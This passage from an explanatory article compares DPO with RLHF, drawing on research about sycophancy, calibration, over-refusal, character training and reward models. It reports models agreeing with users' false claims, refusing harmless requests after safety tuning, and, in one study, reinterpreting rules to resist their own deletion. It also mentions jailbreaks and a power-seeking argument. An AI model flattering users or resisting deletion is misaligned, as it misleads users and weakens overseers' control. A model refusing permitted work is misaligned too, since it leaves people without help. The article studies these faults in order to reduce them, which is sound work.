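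A policy also has a standard besides its implicit reward. It keeps much of its knowledge from pretraining and can use that knowledge to judge an answer in writing. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) argues that models can represent a claim as wrong and still agree with it. In one experiment, the researchers used DPO to make two small models disagree with users' wrong opinions. They also ran a placebo version with the chosen and rejected answers shuffled at random. Their probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, worked about as well after DPO as before.

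Another survey of DPO, by Liu and colleagues, describes a related finding that DPO trains a model to bypass harmful behavior learned in pretraining without removing it. They think this helps explain why jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) can succeed. So DPO seems to change a model's habits more than its knowledge, leaving both useful knowledge and harmful behavior in place.

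### Why both methods might produce flattery

Some AI safety researchers classify the faults of language models by the training signal behind them. Imitating human text teaches a model human vices, automatic checkers reward any trick that passes the check, and model judges reward answers that fool the judge. RLHF and DPO are in the same category because both train a model towards answers that people approve of. The typical fault in that category is sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them despite the evidence.

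An older argument about power-seeking also applies equally to both methods. Raters usually imagine the consequences of an answer rather than carry it out, so they can reward advice that only looks good. They are less likely to reward an elaborate scheme for gaining power, because they would either not understand it or recognize it and reject it. A separate reward model might predict their judgments inaccurately, but it would still approximate how they judge a text.

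This classification is only a rough guide. Many preference pairs no longer record human approval. For example, Olmo 3 uses pairs in which a strong model wrote the chosen answer and a weak model wrote the rejected one.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate how sycophancy grows in training. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the reference policy agrees with it in a share *p* of its answers. In the simplest case, every answer that agrees has a reward *g* higher than every answer that corrects the user. By the formula for the best policy, training multiplies the odds of agreement, *p*/(1 − *p*), by exp(*g*/β).

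If the reference policy agrees 30% of the time (*p* = 0.3) and *g* is 1, the trained policy agrees 54% of the time with β = 1 and 76% with β = 0.5. If the reference policy agrees only 1% of the time, the trained policy agrees about 3% and 7% of the time, respectively. A model that already stuck to the facts therefore still rarely agrees after training.

A reward model can cause the problem even if it prefers corrections on average. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 1, while nine out of ten agreeing answers get 0 and the tenth gets 4. Agreeing answers then average only 0.4. With β = 10, agreement falls slightly, from 30% to 29%. With β = 1, it rises to 50%, because stronger optimization favours the few answers with very high rewards.

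Reward gaps in favour of agreement were common in Shapira and colleagues' experiments. The formula describes the optimum that RLHF and DPO share, so it gives no reason to expect DPO to do better if labellers reward agreement.

### Sycophancy in practice

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) made the most closely matched comparison in *More RLHF, More Trust?*. They fine-tuned three Pythia models and Llama 7B on Anthropic's dialogue data, then trained one copy of each with PPO and another with DPO. PPO used a 6-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same preference comparisons as DPO.

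Li and colleagues then asked each model whether it agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements about groups of people. The share of agreement rose from below 40% in the original models to above 80% with both preference methods. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25%. Supervised fine-tuning, which came before preference training, caused most of both changes. They suggest that the dialogue data made the models more inclined to agree with users, though agreeing with a stereotype could also reflect bias.

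PPO and DPO both made the models leak more private information in a test where users told the model a secret, instructed it not to reveal the secret, and then asked for it. This is a small test of discretion, because the right response depends on weighing an earlier instruction against a later request. Both methods improved the models' recognition of immoral actions by about the same amount. The original models missed 56.8% of such actions, compared with 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO.

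More recent papers study DPO without a matching RLHF run. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measures how often a model gives up a correct answer to a factual question when the user objects. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. Six other contrastive losses, including IPO and SimPO, raised the rate at least as much, while supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers had less than half the effect.

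The preference labels did not favor going along with users' false claims. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and the model gave in to the user in none of them. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time.

The sycophancy appears to come from the difference between the strong and weak models that wrote about half of the pairs. The strong model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the weak one. The implicit reward that best fits such pairs is the log ratio of the two models' probabilities, so the policy learns every way the strong model differs from the weak one. When the researchers swapped the labels, the sycophancy rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 policies trained on responses from different pairs of models, the log ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation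 in the policies' sycophancy.

Removing the most sycophantic examples hardly reduces sycophancy, because the signal is spread across the whole dataset. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) found that sycophancy stayed high even after 60,000 pairs were filtered out. It also found little sycophancy in the individual Olmo 3 pairs.

This is a clear case of a model learning which responses are preferred without learning why. But a separate reward model trained on the same pairs has the same ideal solution, so it could do the same, though nobody has tested whether it does.

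Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, attribute sycophancy mostly to training before DPO. They tested three open models, including Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. The table shows sycophancy before and after DPO.

| Test | Olmo 3 7B, before → after | Tülu 3 8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer after a rebuttal | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
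| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Flatters or spares the user when giving advice | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Across all three models, the preference stage raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The later reinforcement learning stage, which used checkable rewards, also raised Olmo 3's sycophancy on the opinion test, from 81.8% to 93.5%. This result doesn't fully fit a scheme that ties flattery to human approval.

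The two papers report different effect sizes for Olmo 3, possibly because they tested it differently. The first used short objections such as "Are you sure?", while Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to justifications and citations. Olmo 3 already gave in to these rebuttals most of the time before DPO, which left less room for an increase. But both papers found that DPO made Olmo 3 more likely to give up a correct answer and Tülu 3 slightly less likely.

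The content of the reward matters in reinforcement learning too. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes 40 GRPO runs that emphasized or suppressed particular values. Sycophancy ended above the neutral baseline in 19 of the 20 runs that emphasized a value and below it in all 20 that suppressed one, although most of the differences in individual runs were too small to be certain.

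### Knowing when it might be wrong

A model that detects its own uncertainty can hedge, look something up or suggest that the user see a doctor. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident.

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data with three methods and averaged the results over seven tasks. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Error detection is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

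| Further training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

DPO and GRPO both left the model overconfident, and Xie and colleagues attribute the two methods' slightly lower calibration errors to higher accuracy. Suppose the model has to say whether an answer is correct, and 70% of answers of that kind are. Supervised fine-tuning has its lowest loss when the model gives "yes" a probability of 70%, whereas a method that only rewards the better verdict pushes that probability towards 100%. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) also found that supervised fine-tuning improved calibration substantially, while GRPO improved it only slightly.

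Overconfidence can make it hard to control how often a model looks things up. Xie and colleagues let the model look up documents whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. The starting model, which had already been through reinforcement learning, looked up documents for 25 to 30% of questions at almost any threshold, because its confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1. After supervised fine-tuning, that share ranged from about 2% to more than 80%, depending on the threshold.

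All seven tasks have known answers, so the result for GRPO may not carry over to a reward model learned from preferences. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied learned rewards in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asking models to state their confidence from 0 to 10. A PPO model and a DPO model both reported higher confidence than their versions before preference training. The two came from different base models, so the comparison can't show which method is worse.

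### Refusing too much

Discretion also means helping with a harmless request that resembles a dangerous one. There seems to be no matched comparison of RLHF and DPO on over-refusal.

The closest evidence is from Xu and colleagues, whose PPO model was about as safe as their iterative DPO model but had a much higher helpfulness score. Excessive refusal by the DPO model is unlikely to explain all of the gap, because the DPO score was lowest when the model was least safe. When they started DPO from a weaker model, only 55.4% of its answers were safe and its helpfulness score was −4.19. After four rounds of iterative DPO, 99.9% were safe and the score had risen to −2.96.

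DPO can cause over-refusal. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) applied it to a model that was already fairly safe. On one set of real user requests, the share of safe responses rose from 86.0% to 94.2%, but accuracy on a test of over-refusal fell from 91.8% to 80.7%. With preference pairs selected in a more standard way, safety reached 100% and over-refusal accuracy fell as low as 51.8%. The loss was the same, so much of the difference came from the choice of pairs. The experiment did not include a reinforcement learning run for comparison.

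### Teaching the reasons

If labels leave out the reasons, developers can supply them separately. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, developers train a model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers. The model in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* had similar training before DPO, but it refused more harmless requests afterward, which shows that later preference training can still make such a model overcautious.

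Another approach is to write a constitution, a document that describes the character a model should have. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) did this for 11 personas and used DPO to train three small open models. Each constitution had about ten first-person statements. A teacher model read the constitution and wrote the chosen answers in character, while the model in training wrote the rejected answers without seeing the constitution.

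After DPO, the model generated 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself. Supervised fine-tuning on these texts was meant to fill in details that the constitution left out.

To test the result, Maiya and colleagues had the models choose between pairs of traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", without naming their choice, and had another model judge which trait each answer showed. The average correlation between the three models' rankings of about 150 traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after, so the models had converged on similar characters. These characters were also harder to break than characters set by a prompt, and scores on common benchmarks did not fall.

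DPO is therefore compatible with behavior that extends well beyond the training pairs. But the same procedure produced a sycophantic persona and a malicious one that gave harmful advice, so it passes on whatever character the developers write down. The constitutions mostly describe traits and don't explain why those traits are good.

Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that demonstrations of good behavior are often not enough. Claude improved more when it was trained to explain why some actions were better than others, or trained on richer descriptions of its character. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs also improved its behavior on tests that did not resemble this material. Teaching the principles behind good behavior could be more effective than demonstrations alone, and combining the two worked best.

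Model spec midtraining, a method from Anthropic researchers, adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning on demonstrations. In this stage, researchers train the model on many synthetic documents that discuss what its specification contains and why. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents have to explain behavior as a result of values, and mentioning both in the same documents isn't enough.

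Specifications that stated the values behind their rules also generalized better than lists of rules alone. Models given only rules tended to reinterpret them to justify harm, for example by treating their own deletion as an irreversible action that a rule was meant to prevent. Concrete guidance still worked better than general principles.

OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. Its Model Spec is a formal framework for model behavior (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In October 2026, the company removed much of the document's detailed advice on style and organized it around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). OpenAI expects more capable models to use judgment where their instructions give no guidance, and it is exploring ways to teach them why the principles matter. A specification only sets the goal, though, and a developer could train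 towards it with either method.

### Whether the reasons or the loss do the work

The midtraining results suggest that the reasons matter. When the experiments changed what the documents explained, the models generalized differently from demonstrations. None of this work compares DPO with RLHF while keeping the reasons the same. A good test would train four copies of a model, two with DPO and two with RLHF, and include explanations for one copy in each pair. It would then compare how the copies handle cases that no label covers, such as the transplant patient's rice.

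In character training and midtraining, the model is also trained on the explanations with ordinary next-token prediction. These would be hard to teach with a preference loss, since each pair only indicates which answer is better. RLHF has the same limit when its reward model learns only from pairs. Developers can get around it by giving a judge written principles to apply, whether they use its verdicts for reinforcement learning or online DPO.

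### Inspecting and replacing the reward

A separate reward model has a clearer advantage for the people who oversee training. Lambert made this case in early 2024 in *Why reward models are key for alignment*, published in his newsletter, Interconnects. A reward model scores any text without special prompting, so developers can, for instance, write two answers that differ only in political viewpoint and see which one scores higher. Lambert also values the reward model as an intermediate product that people can hold to account.

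His own example shows that a score can be easy to read but hard to understand. He gave a public reward model a sentence one word at a time. The score fell from 2.17 for "I love to" to −0.39 for "I love to walk", then rose to 2.31 for "I love to walk the dog", with no obvious reason for either change.

Lambert accepts that a DPO policy is also a reward model, although reading its reward is more tedious because it requires the reference policy. Leng and colleagues read the implicit reward of a Tülu 2 DPO model and also tested a conventional reward model. They took pairs of identical answers, added a high confidence score to one and a low score to the other, and compared the rewards. Both models gave the confident version a higher reward, even when the answer was bad.

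A developer can test and repair a separate reward model before any policy trains on it, but can test DPO's reward only once the policy has started to learn it. Leng and colleagues fine-tuned a separate reward model on comparisons that favored high confidence only for good answers, then used it to train a new policy. On a set of common-sense questions, the calibration error of Llama 3 8B was 0.12 with the repaired reward model and 0.22 with the original one, at almost the same accuracy. Adding the same comparisons to DPO's loss also reduced calibration error without hurting accuracy.

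A separate reward also gives a developer an obvious place to make a correction. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from rising above its starting level. In the simple case above, where agreement earns one extra point, this penalty is one point.

The implicit reward changes with every update to the policy, so it is a poor fixed standard. A developer can save a copy at any stage, but the copy has the same tendencies as the policy it came from. A separate reward model can stay fixed and remain in use after training, for example to choose among several answers, but it can still be unreliable. If it always scores agreeing with a false claim above correcting it, and the policy agrees 30% of the time, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers raises the rate of agreement to 99.7%.

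Outside auditors often can't use a separate reward model. In early 2024, Lambert knew of only about ten public ones that he could run, and none came from the leading laboratories. By contrast, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 have available checkpoints from before and after DPO, so anyone can compute their implicit rewards.
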